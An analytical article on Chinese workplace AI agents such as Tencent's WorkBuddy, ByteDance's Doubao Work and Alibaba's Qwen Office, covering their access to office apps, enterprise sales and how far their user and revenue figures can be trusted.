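Suppose a salesperson at a company that uses WeCom asks an agent to prepare a proposal for an existing client. *看懂 WorkBuddy 打通企微，上下文只是前菜* (画画, 2026) describes a similar task. An agent that can read only the customer database finds the client's details and past orders, which the salesperson could look up in half an hour. With wider access, it might find that the client is considering a competitor, that deliveries are running late and that the client may not pay an outstanding bill. Any of these could change what the salesperson should offer.

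The table shows where such a company might keep the information.

| What the agent needs | Where it is | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's proposal | Office app's documents | The company |
| Notes from the last client meeting | Office app's meeting records | The company and the employee |
| The client's messages | WeCom chat | The company |
| News of the late deliveries | Internal group chat | The company |
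| The unpaid bill | Finance system | The finance department |
| Permission to offer a discount | Office app's approvals | The sales manager |
| Why the client nearly left last year | A colleague's memory | The colleague |

凤凰网科技's *腾讯WorkBuddy接入企业微信* (2026) reports that employees must personally authorise WorkBuddy to read their mail and meetings, even after their company has connected it to WeCom. They must also confirm any message before the agent sends it.

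An agent with no connection to the office app can't reach most of these records, so the salesperson has to collect them. 爱范儿's *企业微信和 WorkBuddy 组了个王炸局，AI 终于不用人伺候了* (2026), an enthusiastic review by an outlet with early access, gives a rough idea of how long this takes. AI used to save the outlet's staff about 20 minutes on a monthly report, but they could spend 15 minutes gathering the material. If connecting the agent to WeCom eliminates that work, the net saving rises from five minutes to 20.

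The finance system and the colleague's memory are also outside the office app, so Tencent's own agent has the same problem. A manager on the WorkBuddy team told DoNews that AI often fails to close the monthly accounts for this reason. The bank statements are in online banking, the invoices are in the tax system, and the accounting records are in the company's ERP, the software that manages its finances and stock. Only the finance staff know why a particular payment doesn't match.

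Some useful information is also on the employee's own computer. In a test by 数智奔流 (*WorkBuddy住进企业微信，AI同事几分靠谱？*, 2026), a new user with no work records in WeCom asked WorkBuddy what they had been busy with. WorkBuddy still produced a list from its own past sessions and the folders on the user's desktop. This may make the employee uncomfortable, but it shows how a desktop agent can be useful before a company connects it to anything.

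### Can rivals' agents get in?

All three owners have opened their apps to at least some outside agents. DingTalk published a first set of command-line tools on 27 March, months before the larger July release. DingTalk Global (2026) names Claude Code and Cursor among the agents that can use the tools. DingTalk's technology chief, Zhu Hong, said the aim was for every AI agent to use DingTalk as naturally as it uses a computer's built-in commands.

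DingTalk's first release covered ten functions, including calendars, contacts, attendance and to-do lists, but not chat history or approvals. Feishu published its own tools within 24 hours of DingTalk's, according to *Feishu and DingTalk Launching CLIs is a Practical Rejection* (2026), and they covered much more. By August, an outside agent could use them to read Feishu chats, search documents, and approve or reject requests.

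WeCom followed on 18 August, opening messages, documents, mail, meetings and other functions to customers of every size. It had previously limited this access by company size and qualifications. 第一财经's *企微全面开放CLI和MCP，各类Agent可直接打通* (2026) mentions OpenAI's Codex among the agents that can connect, and 钛媒体's *企微CLI、MCP全面开放，WorkBuddy、DeepSeek等均可接入* adds agents from DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company.

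Neither report mentions the two closest competitors, Doubao Work and Qwen Office, so it's unclear how well they work inside WeCom. 画画 writes that WorkBuddy can connect to the rival office apps Feishu and DingTalk.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the first view, in which only the owner's agent can read the app's data. An owner could still restrict access later, or give its own agent new functions before outside agents get them. But blocking outside agents would annoy customers who already use one, and might push them towards a more open office app.

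### What the owner keeps

Outside agents can read a lot in Feishu, but they are less suited to working for a whole team. With Feishu's command-line tools, an agent acts under one user's identity. Lark (2026) warns that the agent could leak sensitive data or take actions nobody authorised, and recommends keeping the connected bot out of group chats. Otherwise a colleague could ask the bot for a file that only that user has permission to open.

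ByteDance sells its "AI colleague" for this use. The agent has its own Feishu account, so it doesn't have to use anyone else's permissions. An administrator approves its creation, and the team decides which documents and groups it can see. The company can also keep sensitive groups private so that the agent doesn't share their messages in other chats.

极客公园's *豆包工作 AI 同事发布* (2026) describes a trial in the outlet's content and events department, which spreads its work over more than ten Feishu groups. When the reviewer asked for the status of an upcoming event, the agent read several group chats and the related documents and tables, then listed the remaining tasks without needing more permissions. An agent using the reviewer's account would have missed any group the reviewer wasn't in.

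极客公园 also describes how the fashion brand Teenie Weenie uses two AI colleagues in 77 shops. One reads the company's central database and writes advice for each shop. The other passes the advice to shop managers and follows up, but has no access to the database. An outside agent could do the same analysis, but the company would need another way to control what each manager sees.

The off-road vehicle maker Mengshi gets less from Feishu's old records. Its AI colleague checks suppliers' test data before a part goes into mass production and alerts the responsible engineer to problems. This now takes at most 30 minutes, down from half a day. These results probably come from ByteDance or its customers. Mengshi's own team wrote the review rules and the data come from suppliers, so Feishu is useful mainly for giving the AI colleague an identity and a way to reach the engineers.

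Tencent has a similar advantage in administration. WeCom and WorkBuddy share accounts, and an employee's access ends automatically when they leave the company, as 钛媒体 reported in October. With an outside agent, the IT department may have to manage a second set of accounts.

So the owners' advantage seems to lie more in accounts and permissions than in the stored data. This advantage should matter little to a salesperson working alone and most to large companies, which have many people to manage and more to lose from a leak.

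### WorkBuddy's lead and Feishu's new users

WorkBuddy's closest rivals by desktop visits in June were ByteDance's TRAE and Alibaba's QoderWork, according to 新立场. Neither grew out of an office app. Alibaba's Wukong did, but it was not in the top three. The ranking supports the second view, although it may not count people who used Wukong inside DingTalk.

高 and 赵 put WorkBuddy's average daily users at around a million by early August, more than any Chinese rival had. It clearly hadn't needed WeCom to attract individuals, but it did have access to office records. From June, Tencent connected it to Tencent Docs, online storage and Lexiang, a product that companies use to organise their knowledge.

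WorkBuddy passed 10 million daily users in early November, about three weeks after it joined WeCom's contact list. WeCom may have contributed, but Tencent was also advertising heavily and had just released a new model. Comparing daily users before and after 14 October, split by whether they came through WeCom, would show how much WeCom added.

Qwen Office is better evidence for the first view. It had the most monthly users by October, two months after it launched with a connection to DingTalk. 晚点LatePost reports that QuestMobile's latest count for Qwen Office includes people who use it inside DingTalk. An office app can evidently get many people to try an agent quickly, though some may have used it only once.

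Caixin reports, citing an employee at a Chinese messaging company, that Feishu's users surged while it was the only Chinese messaging platform that OpenClaw supported. It gives no figure for the increase. If the account is right, Feishu gained users by working with an agent ByteDance didn't own. That is a reason for office apps to be open to other companies' agents, and it undermines the idea that an owner benefits most by keeping the app's records for its own agent.

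Feishu could not keep that advantage for long. WeCom's developers have made an OpenClaw plugin that can list conversations and fetch messages, and DingTalk's tools are open to outside agents too.

### Two companies and their office apps

晚点LatePost describes a consumer company that took about a year to decide to move from DingTalk to Feishu. The company set up an AI project team in 2025. In early 2026 its IT and personnel departments reviewed employees' work and chose three kinds of job where AI could take over some repetitive tasks: placing online ads, supporting business customers, and looking after consumers in its own chat groups.

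The managers saw little difference between the basic functions of the two apps. Feishu's attraction was its user community, where people share examples of how they use AI. They weren't sure where AI would be useful, and hoped employees would see these examples and recognise tasks of their own to try it on.

In this case, the company chose its office app because of AI, which supports the first view. But it also counts against the idea that stored records tie a customer to an app, because the company was prepared to leave DingTalk, with its approval rules and years of work habits, for other people's ideas about AI. Those ideas would have been useful with almost any good agent, so Feishu's community may be an advantage that ByteDance's competitors can copy.

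A second consumer company, a large global one, uses two office apps, WeCom and Feishu. Its shops contact customers through WeCom. Feishu has stronger office functions but costs considerably more, and the company is still comparing their prices.

Owning an office app helps an AI vendor less when customers divide their work between apps. A company might keep its customer messages in WeCom and its product documents in Feishu, for example. An agent that can read only one of these apps would lack information it needs to write a client proposal, so the company would do better with an agent that connects to both, whoever makes it.

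Switching office apps is slow, especially for big companies. 晚点LatePost reports that approving a project, inviting bids and buying the software can take a large company half a year. After the company signs a contract, Feishu's salespeople spend about another half-year running workshops and internal competitions to get more departments to use the app. Going from the start of the project to wide use can therefore take about a year, not counting the time spent deciding whether to switch.

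Adding an agent is much easier. An employee can install WorkBuddy on their own, and a company that already uses WeCom can connect it without moving its data. One carmaker has bought seats for all three office agents. Most companies will therefore probably keep their current office app and look for an agent that works with it. The app's owner has the first chance to sell them one, but a better outside agent can compete if the app gives it enough access.

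### How to tell which view is right

Renewal rates would be the most useful evidence. If the first view is right, companies that use DingTalk should renew Qwen Office more often than companies that don't, and the same should be true of Feishu users with Doubao Work and WeCom users with WorkBuddy. If the office app adds little, companies of similar size should renew at about the same rate whether or not they use it.

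The comparison would need care, because DingTalk's paid AI editions include Qwen Office. Suppose 80% of Qwen Office customers with DingTalk renew, compared with 60% without it. Some of that 20-point gap could come from companies that wanted DingTalk's other features and hardly used Qwen Office. It would be better to count only customers whose employees use Qwen Office regularly, and to compare how much they spend beyond the standard allowance.

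A company could run a more direct test by giving WorkBuddy and an outside agent the same 50 jobs in WeCom, with the same permissions. If WorkBuddy finished many more of them, Tencent would still have an advantage despite opening WeCom. If the two did about equally well, the company could repeat the test with its finance system connected. A large improvement for both agents would suggest that access to business records matters more than owning the office app.

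## Whether Chinese companies will pay for office AI

Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at AInnovation, a Chinese company that builds AI systems for businesses, doubts that office agents will sell easily in China. Zhang told Yicai Global that American agents replace people in operating software that employers already pay for. Chinese companies are not yet fully used to paying for SaaS. Zhang said they buy to cut costs and work more efficiently, so they will see an agent's value only if it fits closely into a particular business process. AInnovation sells such tailored systems, so Zhang has an interest in this conclusion, but the figures on Chinese software spending mostly support it.

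### Why China spends little on software

Chinese customers spent 132.5 billion yuan (about $20 billion) on SaaS in 2025, according to *云计算产业发展研究报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2026). That was 16% of their spending on public cloud services, compared with 42% worldwide. Most of the rest of the Chinese spending went on renting computing power. IDC's figures for the first half of 2025, in Tencent Cloud's *2025H1 China Public Cloud Services Market Tracker* (2025), imply a higher Chinese share, about 25%. Ngai and Leung (2026), in *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, put China's whole software market at about a quarter of America's $237 billion, and write that Chinese firms routinely build their own tools instead of buying them.

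Selling software to Chinese companies was difficult long before office AI. In *Where are China's SaaS giants*, Lillian Li (2020) describes small companies that could hire people cheaply to do a job by hand, had little cash for new systems, and had become used to pirated software in the 2000s. Larger companies could pay but wanted everything customised. Three factories in the same industry might check quality in different ways, and each would expect the software to match its own procedure. Li also worried that DingTalk, Feishu and WeCom, the office apps owned by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, would reinforce the idea that software should be free. If they did, the three companies are now trying to charge customers whom their own apps encouraged to expect free software.

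Chinese companies do pay readily to get customers. 晚点LatePost points out that Taobao, Douyin and the delivery platform Meituan give merchants free software for running a shop, bring them buyers, and then take a considerable share of the merchants' profits.

Low wages still matter, because they make the time an agent saves worth less. Suppose an office worker costs 10,000 yuan a month in China and $6,000 in the United States, and a seat costs 198 yuan (about $30) a month in both countries. The Chinese employer has to save about 2% of the worker's time, or three and a half hours a month, to cover the price of the seat. The American employer has to save less than an hour.

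Three and a half hours a month is only ten minutes per working day, so low wages don't make the agent a bad purchase. But the company benefits financially only if the worker uses those minutes well or it can eventually hire fewer people. Ngai and Leung write that large Chinese companies, especially state-owned ones, value having many employees and resist automation.

The habit is also weaker than it was. Li cited estimates of $3.7 billion to $6 billion for China's SaaS market in 2019. The 2019 and 2025 figures come from different researchers, but the market has probably at least tripled since 2019, and it grew 36% in 2025.

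Some Chinese companies already pay for AI by subscription. Li Na reports in *SaaS Demand Remains Stable as Firms Drive AI Transformation* that Kingdee, a large Chinese maker of business software, earned 146 million yuan from subscriptions to its AI products in the first half of 2026, 283% more than a year earlier. That is still a small sum, about what 123,000 WorkBuddy seats would bring in over six months.

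### Three salespeople and their targets

晚点LatePost spoke to salespeople at all three companies for an article published on 2 December. One at Tencent Cloud had sold only 100 to 200 WorkBuddy seats in eight months. One at Volcano Engine had sold no Doubao Work since its launch in August, and their most likely buyer before the end of the year was a company with about 1,000 employees. The Alibaba Cloud salesperson mentioned earlier dealt mostly with customers who were still trialling the product.

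These single interviews can't show what a typical salesperson sells. The timing also makes sales look worse than they are, because a large company needs about half a year to buy new software, and by early December Doubao Work had been out for little more than three months and WorkBuddy's enterprise edition for six. Tencent must be selling a lot of WorkBuddy in other ways, such as through resellers or personal subscriptions, because its $500 million of annualised revenue would equal about 1.4 million business seats at the list price.

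The interviews are more useful for understanding salespeople's incentives. A senior salesperson at Tencent Cloud usually has a sales target of tens of millions of yuan a year. The table shows how many WorkBuddy orders, at 198 yuan per seat per month, it would take to reach 20 million yuan, the low end of that range.

| Order | Seats | Revenue per year | Orders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, for a few staff | 15 | 36,000 yuan | 561 |
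| Large company's first order | 100 | 238,000 yuan | 84 |
| Everyone at a company of 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.4 million yuan | 8 or 9 |
| Everyone at a company of 10,000 | 10,000 | 23.8 million yuan | 1 |

The salesperson would have to sell about 8,400 seats, which would take either 561 small contracts or contracts with 84 large companies. No one can negotiate 561 contracts in a year, and 84 would be a lot even without the tendering.

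Cloud services offer a quicker route. Chinese customers spend about four times as much on rented computing power as on SaaS, so there are more big contracts to win. A model API can also bring in more money without another sale, because customers pay more as their software uses more tokens. Chinese businesses used 114 trillion tokens on cloud models in 2024 and 1,944 trillion in 2025, according to Lizzie Li of IDC, who expects about 40,000 trillion in 2026. A salesperson who signed up an API customer early could have benefited from much of that growth. A seat, by contrast, brings in 198 yuan a month until its user runs out of credits.

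One Tencent Cloud salesperson had no target for WorkBuddy seats and left most of the work to a few new graduates. A Volcano Engine sales team had to sell about 3,000 seats in 2026 across Doubao Work, TRAE and similar products. At Doubao Work's price, those seats would bring in only about 7 million yuan a year. Some of the weak sales may therefore be due more to how the companies reward their staff than to customers' unwillingness to pay.

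### From a trial to a large order

Approval takes longest, partly because several departments have to agree. It is also harder to get because Chinese companies commonly approve budgets project by project. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money*, a commentary by the LeadLeo Research Institute, argues that subscriptions fit this system badly and that a customised project with a fixed cost is easier to approve.

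The products also change faster than companies can buy them. 晚点LatePost reports that an advantage in any one feature rarely lasts half a year, so the agent a company picks in a trial may no longer be the best one when the contract is ready. This gives companies a good reason to wait or start small. Feishu's salespeople try to speed up the decision by getting to know managers who can make it themselves. They particularly look for heirs of family businesses, who are often keen to try new technology, and sometimes invite them to play tennis.

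Companies that buy office AI usually place small orders. One with more than 10,000 employees may buy 100 seats, enough for less than 1% of its staff, and consider more only after testing and installing the software. A small firm may need only 10 or 20 seats, for finance or legal staff.

The company then has to connect the agent to its old systems. Many large companies have used theirs for years, with data scattered across them and different access rules in each. *入职要老板审批，上班是个「e 人」，豆包工作 AI 同事让我们离不开了* (Zhang, 2026), a review for 爱范儿, describes how ByteDance's "AI colleague" connects to such systems. If an old system has an interface for other software, the company can use a plug-in; otherwise, the agent can work through the program's screens. The company can keep its old system, but must decide whether the agent logs in with an employee's permissions or its own account.

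Concerns about data security can stop a purchase. Banks, government bodies and hospitals often prefer to run models on their own machines, and IDC describes this as a separate market with its own purchasing and delivery. *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* attributes some of the reluctance to distrust of the cloud companies themselves.

Tencent has tried to meet these concerns with a finance edition of WorkBuddy for investment research, compliance and credit checks. Administrators of the enterprise edition can restrict which files, commands and websites an agent may use, and keep sensitive information from reaching the model. IT168's *腾讯WorkBuddy覆盖50%中国企业500强，完成90亿次任务请求* (2026) lists Shenzhen Airlines and Guangdong province's data agency among the organisations using these controls. So strict security rules don't always prevent a sale, though they probably slow it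 down.

### The carmaker that may build its own agent

The carmaker that bought seats for all three agents had got through most of this process, but it may not remain a customer. 晚点LatePost reports that it is now considering building its own agent, having found after trying the three that developing one was easier than it had thought. Whichever product it used, it needed people to adapt its old systems, and it still had to consider data security.

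AI coding tools have made it more realistic for companies to build their own office AI instead of buying it. A company's IT department or a small contractor can now do work that once needed a large team of engineers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all sell such tools, so they are helping customers build alternatives to the office agents they also sell.

If the carmaker built its agent on a Qwen or Doubao model, Alibaba or ByteDance would lose the seats but could still sell the carmaker tokens and computing power. Tencent would have more to lose, because it depends more on WorkBuddy's own revenue.

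Small developers are competing for the same budgets. One spent a few weeks adapting a manufacturer's internal tools so that staff would spend less time on minor procedures. The manufacturer, which has several billion yuan in annual revenue, paid a one-time fee of 300,000 yuan, about the price of 126 agent seats for a year. It presumably still has to pay for maintenance and any models the tools use, but it doesn't have to pay a fee for each employee.

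Another developer and the boss of a tax and accounting firm that had done almost no business online spent a month building a system together. It links 15 steps, from publishing articles that attract potential clients to talking to them on WeCom and passing them to a salesperson. The developer estimates that it does the work of a team with three or four roles using about a sixth of the labour, and that it brings in seven or eight extra clients a month. The firm pays 2,980 yuan a month, the price of 15 agent seats.

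The estimate comes from the person selling the system, but the firm can easily check it by counting its new clients. The firm is also paying for new business, which Chinese companies have long been willing to do. A general office agent that produces better spreadsheets is harder to sell. 晚点LatePost argues that speeding up one step in a long chain of work is not enough reason to keep paying.

It's less clear that developers can make a living this way. Ngai and Leung put the average pay of a Chinese AI engineer at about 402,000 yuan a year, or 33,500 a month. At 2,980 yuan a month, the developer would need more than 11 months to cover one month of an engineer's pay. Custom systems will seriously threaten office agents only if developers can reuse most of their work for the next customer, which was the difficulty Li described in 2020. Even Yonyou, one of China's best-known business software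 companies, has found that complex projects for large customers take longer to install and delay its revenue, according to Bamboo Works' *Yonyou IPO tests whether AI will rewrite the software business*.

### The companies' reply

Some large companies have already signed up for office AI. China Resources, a state-owned conglomerate, and Air China use Doubao Work, and the carmaker Changan uses Qwen Office. Tencent names the network equipment maker H3C and the retailer Suning as customers. Sceptics expect organisations like these to be slow and cautious, so their interest is some evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how many seats they bought.

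Tencent addresses the problem of small orders by charging for use, which could bring in much more from 100 busy users than 100 seat fees would. For small companies, it relies on local resellers. A reseller in a medium-sized city may already deal with hundreds of businesses and can install the software for them, so Tencent doesn't have to send an expensive salesperson to sell 15 seats.

The best evidence that Chinese companies will pay for office AI is the growth of WorkBuddy, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than five times that of the second, according to 钛媒体. The starting point was low, because the enterprise edition was on sale for less than four weeks of the second quarter. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese customers won't pay. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) concluded in the summer that general AI assistants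 earned little in China, with video generation the exception. Tencent's November results make that conclusion look too pessimistic, at least for office agents.

Growth over two quarters mostly measures first purchases, though, and some of these come from curiosity or fear of falling behind.

### What customers have measured

Most published customer figures don't measure savings. IT168 reports that H3C's employees have 1.3 million conversations a day with WorkBuddy, which shows heavy use but not what the company gets from it. Suning cut its token use by 10% by adjusting its agents. That makes them cheaper to run but doesn't show that they were worth buying.

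Changan, a big customer, was evidently still working out in September whether AI agents were worth the money. Jing Xiaofei, a manager in its efficiency department, told Yicai Global that agents can make some kinds of work several times or even tens of times more efficient. Jing added that Changan wants to analyse costs and benefits more systematically, to ensure that it gains more than it spends.

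Mengshi's result is closer to what a buyer needs to know, although it covers only one well-defined task. Each check of suppliers' test data takes about three and a half hours less. At the wage assumed earlier, one check a month would roughly cover a 198-yuan seat, and an engineer's time is probably worth more than that wage.

The dairy company Adopt a Cow would be a good place to measure AI's effect on a whole process. Zhang describes how it uses separate AI colleagues for milk supply, production, deliveries to warehouses and customer orders. If a production line breaks down, the AI colleagues can work out which regions will run short and suggest what to do. Comparing late orders and wasted milk before and after the company introduced them would be more convincing than counting the minutes each employee saved.

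Surveys show mixed financial results from AI in general. Li Jiaying's *AI moving to stage of biz-scale deployment* (2026) reports that about 52% of Chinese chief executives in a PwC survey said AI had raised their revenue. But Ngai, who chairs McKinsey's offices in Greater China, says that only about 40% of companies worldwide get a financial return from AI, and that for most of those it contributes less than 5% of operating earnings. Ngai adds in Caixin's *McKinsey's China Chief Explains Why Some Businesses Haven't Reaped the Benefits* (2026) that Chinese companies are the most active in adopting AI but struggle to turn its use into results. These figures cover every kind of AI, from factory inspection to advertising, so they are weak evidence of whether companies will pay 198 yuan for an office seat.

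### Evidence that would decide the question

A customer could test the benefit fairly cheaply by choosing 200 employees who do similar work, giving seats to 100 of them at random, and comparing the two groups after three months. The seats would cost about 59,000 yuan at list price. The customer should count finished work, errors and overtime, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. None of the customer accounts above includes such a comparison group.

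The best evidence for the market as a whole will be how much the first customers spend in their second year. WorkBuddy's earliest enterprise customers enter their second year in June 2027, and those of Qwen Office and Doubao Work in August. Suppose 100 companies each start with 100 seats. If 30 leave and the rest stay the same size, the seller loses 30% of its seat revenue. If 30 leave but 20 of the others expand to 500 seats each, revenue rises by half. Revenue can therefore grow even if many customers leave, as long as some of the others find the agent useful enough to give it to many more employees at full price.

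The number of companies that sign up will be less informative. In August, the head of office AI at one of the three companies told 晚点LatePost that success would mean nearly all of China's top 2,000 companies buying an office agent, with one seller taking more than half of the revenue. If all 2,000 bought 100 seats each, they would pay a total of about 475 million yuan a year, roughly an eighth of what DingTalk earned in 2025. At 1,000 seats each, they would pay 4.75 billion yuan.

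## What the published user and revenue figures measure

ByteDance published its first results for Doubao Work at 19:57 on 18 November 2026, three minutes before Tencent's results call began. 刘 saw this as an attempt to upstage Tencent. Tencent then gave its first revenue figure for WorkBuddy. Alibaba has published neither daily users nor revenue for Qwen Office, but on 1 December QuestMobile ranked it first by monthly users (叶, 2026, *QuestMobile：AI办公应用规模三个月增长84.4%*).

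| Product | Figure | Published | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | Over 10 million daily users | 18 November | Tencent | Early November |
| WorkBuddy | Over $500 million annualised | 18 November | Tencent | Seven days of gross revenue |
| Doubao Work | Over 8 million daily users | 18 November | ByteDance | Not stated |
| Doubao Work | Over 2 billion yuan ($300 million) annualised | 18 November | ByteDance | Business customers only, period not stated |
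| Qwen Office | Over 46.7 million monthly users | 1 December | QuestMobile | October, including use inside DingTalk |

### Daily and monthly users

Someone who opens an agent once in October adds one to its monthly users but only about 0.03 to its average daily users. A product that many people try occasionally can therefore have more monthly users but fewer daily users than one that a smaller group uses regularly.

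QuestMobile counted 46.7 million monthly users for Qwen Office, 36.7 million for WorkBuddy and 19.3 million for Doubao Work in October, according to 界面's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). WorkBuddy's lead over Doubao Work is fairly reliable because it appears in both the daily and monthly counts.

Qwen Office's position is much less certain, because QuestMobile had ranked it third a month earlier, behind WorkBuddy and an agent from Baidu. The September figures below come from 李's *3大巨头、19款应用，争抢AI时代的第一张船票* (2026), and 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile：9月AI综合助手用户达11.57亿 同比增长44%* (2026) gives the same figures.

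| Monthly users | September | October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | 32.4 million | 36.7 million | Up 13% |
| Qwen Office | 7.9 million | 46.7 million | Nearly six times as many |
| Doubao Work | Under 7.9 million (fifth place) | 19.3 million | More than doubled |

Some of Qwen Office's increase may be real growth, since in late September Alibaba announced DingTalk editions that include it. But QuestMobile probably changed what it counted, and may have started counting use inside DingTalk only in October. In early September, 每日经济新闻 reported that Qwen Office had more than 30 million users after its first month. That is hard to reconcile with QuestMobile's 7.9 million for September unless QuestMobile was leaving out DingTalk or most of the early users had already stopped using Qwen Office.

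徐 and 周 write that, within DingTalk, QuestMobile counted only people who interacted with Qwen Office during the month, not everyone who had access. The figure therefore does measure use, but a single question would presumably be enough to be counted, and DingTalk has about 200 million monthly users who might ask one.

QuestMobile's totals probably also count some people twice. In October it found just over 110 million users of AI office products on phones and 82.3 million on computers. These add up to almost exactly the 193 million it gives for the whole market, so someone who uses the products on both a phone and a computer seems to count as two users. If QuestMobile added up each product's devices in the same way, its figure of 46.7 million Qwen Office users is too high.

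The daily figures are also uncertain because neither Tencent nor ByteDance said whether it was reporting an average or its best day. The difference matters for a product that people use mainly at work. In August, 高 and 赵 reported that WorkBuddy's daily users varied a lot between weekdays and weekends. For example, a product with 10 million users every weekday and 4 million on Saturdays and Sundays would average 8.3 million a day.

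### How seven days of sales became $500 million

WorkBuddy's annualized revenue of $500 million is equivalent to about $1.37 million a day. Lau said that Tencent calculated the annual figure from the latest seven days of revenue, whereas 晚点LatePost writes that it used the seven days with the highest revenue. Both could be right, since the latest week of a fast-growing product may also be its best, but Tencent hasn't published the daily figures needed to check this.

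卫夕指北 points out that the week fell around the release of Tencent's Hy4 model on 4 November and the end of a free offer on WorkBuddy on 15 November. A new model can bring a burst of purchases from people who want to try it. The effect of the free offer is harder to judge. If people bought a month's plan when the offer ended and then didn't renew, revenue that week was unusually high. But if many people were still using WorkBuddy for free during part of the week, revenue may have risen afterwards.

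The table shows how much the choice of week could matter.

| Revenue in the chosen week | Normal revenue per day | Annual revenue at the normal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a normal week | $1.37 million | $500 million |
| 10% above normal | $1.25 million | $455 million |
| 30% above normal | $1.05 million | $385 million |
| 50% above normal | $0.91 million | $333 million |
| Twice the normal level | $0.68 million | $250 million |

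If the week was 30% above normal, Tencent's figure overstates WorkBuddy's usual sales by $115 million. It could still be a fair forecast, because sales that started at the lower rate of $385 million a year and grew 5% a month would total about $510 million over the following year.

Annual plans could distort a weekly figure much more. If a customer paid 2,376 yuan for a year's seat and Tencent counted all of it in the week it arrived, that seat would add about 124,000 yuan to the annualised figure. Companies normally spread such payments over the year in their accounts, but Tencent hasn't explained how it treated them here.

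The $500 million is also gross revenue, before payments to the suppliers of outside models. 卫夕指北 notes that Tencent runs some of these models itself, may buy access to others, and hasn't disclosed the split. To take hypothetical percentages, if 40% of WorkBuddy's revenue came from work done on models Tencent buys access to, and the suppliers received 70% of that, Tencent would keep $360 million of the $500 million.

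WorkBuddy's quarterly revenue grew more than fivefold, and one good week would distort that figure less. But Tencent gave no amount for either quarter, so the growth doesn't help check the $500 million. Revenue may not have grown faster than use, because 李 reports that WorkBuddy's monthly users rose 647% in the third quarter.

### Doubao Work's 2 billion yuan

ByteDance's revenue figure appears narrower than Tencent's. It covers only business customers, while Tencent's covers all of WorkBuddy's revenue, including what individuals pay. Yicai Global also describes ByteDance's figure as recurring revenue, which normally means subscriptions and excludes one-off purchases such as extra tokens. Those purchases are an important part of Tencent's plan for WorkBuddy.

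In another respect it may be broader. ByteDance sells Doubao Work to businesses together with Feishu, and hasn't explained how it divides the money between them. Suppose a company buys Feishu with a list price of 600,000 yuan a year and Doubao Work with a list price of 400,000, and pays 800,000 for both after a discount. ByteDance could reasonably calculate Doubao Work's share in any of these ways:

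- 400,000 yuan, if it applies the whole discount to Feishu.
- 320,000 yuan, if it applies the same discount to both products.
- 200,000 yuan, if it counts only what the customer paid above Feishu's list price.

The highest figure is twice the lowest, although the customer pays the same amount in every case. ByteDance could report an even higher figure by counting the whole contract, and it hasn't ruled this out.

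At the list price of 198 yuan a month, revenue of 2 billion yuan a year would take about 842,000 seats, or roughly one for every ten of Doubao Work's daily users. That is a lot to sell in less than three months, especially as the product started with a 30-day free trial. The figure is more plausible if many existing Feishu customers added Doubao Work to their contracts, but then it would matter more how the revenue is divided between the two products.

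### Revenue per daily user

Annualised revenue per daily user is about $50 for WorkBuddy and $37.50 for Doubao Work. WorkBuddy therefore seems to earn a third more from each user, which would support Tencent's argument for charging by use.

The difference is too small to rely on. If WorkBuddy's chosen week was 30% above normal, its revenue per daily user would fall to $38.50, almost the same as Doubao Work's. Also subtracting the illustrative payments to model suppliers would lower it to about $28. Doubao Work's figure would rise if it included what individuals pay, and fall if any Feishu revenue were removed.

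An average also doesn't show how unevenly users spend. If about 7,000 of the roughly 10 million daily users spent 40,000 yuan a month on tokens, as Lau said some do, they would account for the entire $500 million. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but Tencent could still lose most of its users and little of its revenue, or a few users and most of its revenue.

The same calculation for Qwen Office requires its daily user and revenue figures. Its monthly user count is a poor substitute, because people who use it only occasionally in DingTalk may bring in little revenue.

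### Who counts as a customer

On 29 October, Tencent said that WorkBuddy's enterprise edition "covered" 60% of China's top 100 companies and half of the top 500, IT168 reported. On the November call, Tencent described the same 60% as "customers".

Neither word necessarily means a company pays. A person in the office AI industry told 晚点LatePost that sellers can count companies whose staff have only tried a few AI functions in WeCom, Feishu's documents, DingTalk or Taobao's system for merchants. The person was describing the industry in general and didn't accuse Tencent.

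Even if all the companies pay, their number is a poor guide to revenue. Half of the top 500 is 250 companies. If each bought 100 seats, a typical first order for a large company, together they would pay about 59 million yuan ($9 million) a year, less than 2% of WorkBuddy's annualised revenue. To account for all of it, they would have to average about 5,600 seats each. So either some of these companies have bought far more than 100 seats, or most of the money comes from smaller firms and individuals.

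The number of "enterprise users" is also unclear. 徐 and 周 report that Qwen Office had more than 55 million in early December, which is more than the total monthly users QuestMobile counted for it in October. Qwen Office may have grown in November, but the 55 million more likely includes people who used it once through their employer and never came back.

### Selling codes to resellers

A team can raise its annualised revenue without finding more users. 高 and 赵 report that, while Alibaba's three earlier office agents were competing with each other, one team persuaded friendly resellers to buy redemption codes in bulk. The resellers then gradually sold the codes to real customers, who activated them. An insider explained the motive by comparing annualised revenue to an exam score.

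Suppose a reseller buys 1,000 one-month codes in a single week, paying the seller 198 yuan each, or 198,000 yuan in total, and its customers activate 100 codes a month. Annualizing the seller's revenue from that month gives about 2.4 million yuan, while annualizing it from that week gives 10.3 million. But the customers use only about 240,000 yuan of the product a year, and the reseller won't need more codes for ten months.

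The reseller does pay, so the sale isn't necessarily fraudulent, but annualising the revenue assumes that the reseller will keep buying at the same rate. There is no public evidence that this practice affected any of the autumn figures for WorkBuddy, Doubao Work or Qwen Office. The practice is still a good reason to be careful with annualised revenue based on short periods, especially when a company sells through resellers and managers judge teams by the result.

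### Figures that would allow a fair comparison

Four figures, which all three companies must already have or could easily calculate, would make the products much easier to compare:

- The number of paid seats, with the average price customers actually paid. Without the price, Alibaba's Singles' Day offer adds 100,000 paying users for about 1,000 yuan.
- The share of customers who renew, and how much they spend when they do.
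- Revenue over a full quarter. One week that is 30% above normal raises a quarter's total by only about 2%.
- Revenue after payments to outside model suppliers. This matters most for WorkBuddy, but also for Doubao Work now that its customers can choose other companies' models.

ByteDance and Alibaba would also have to publish the rule they use to divide the price of a package among the products in it.

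## Whether the revenue can become profit

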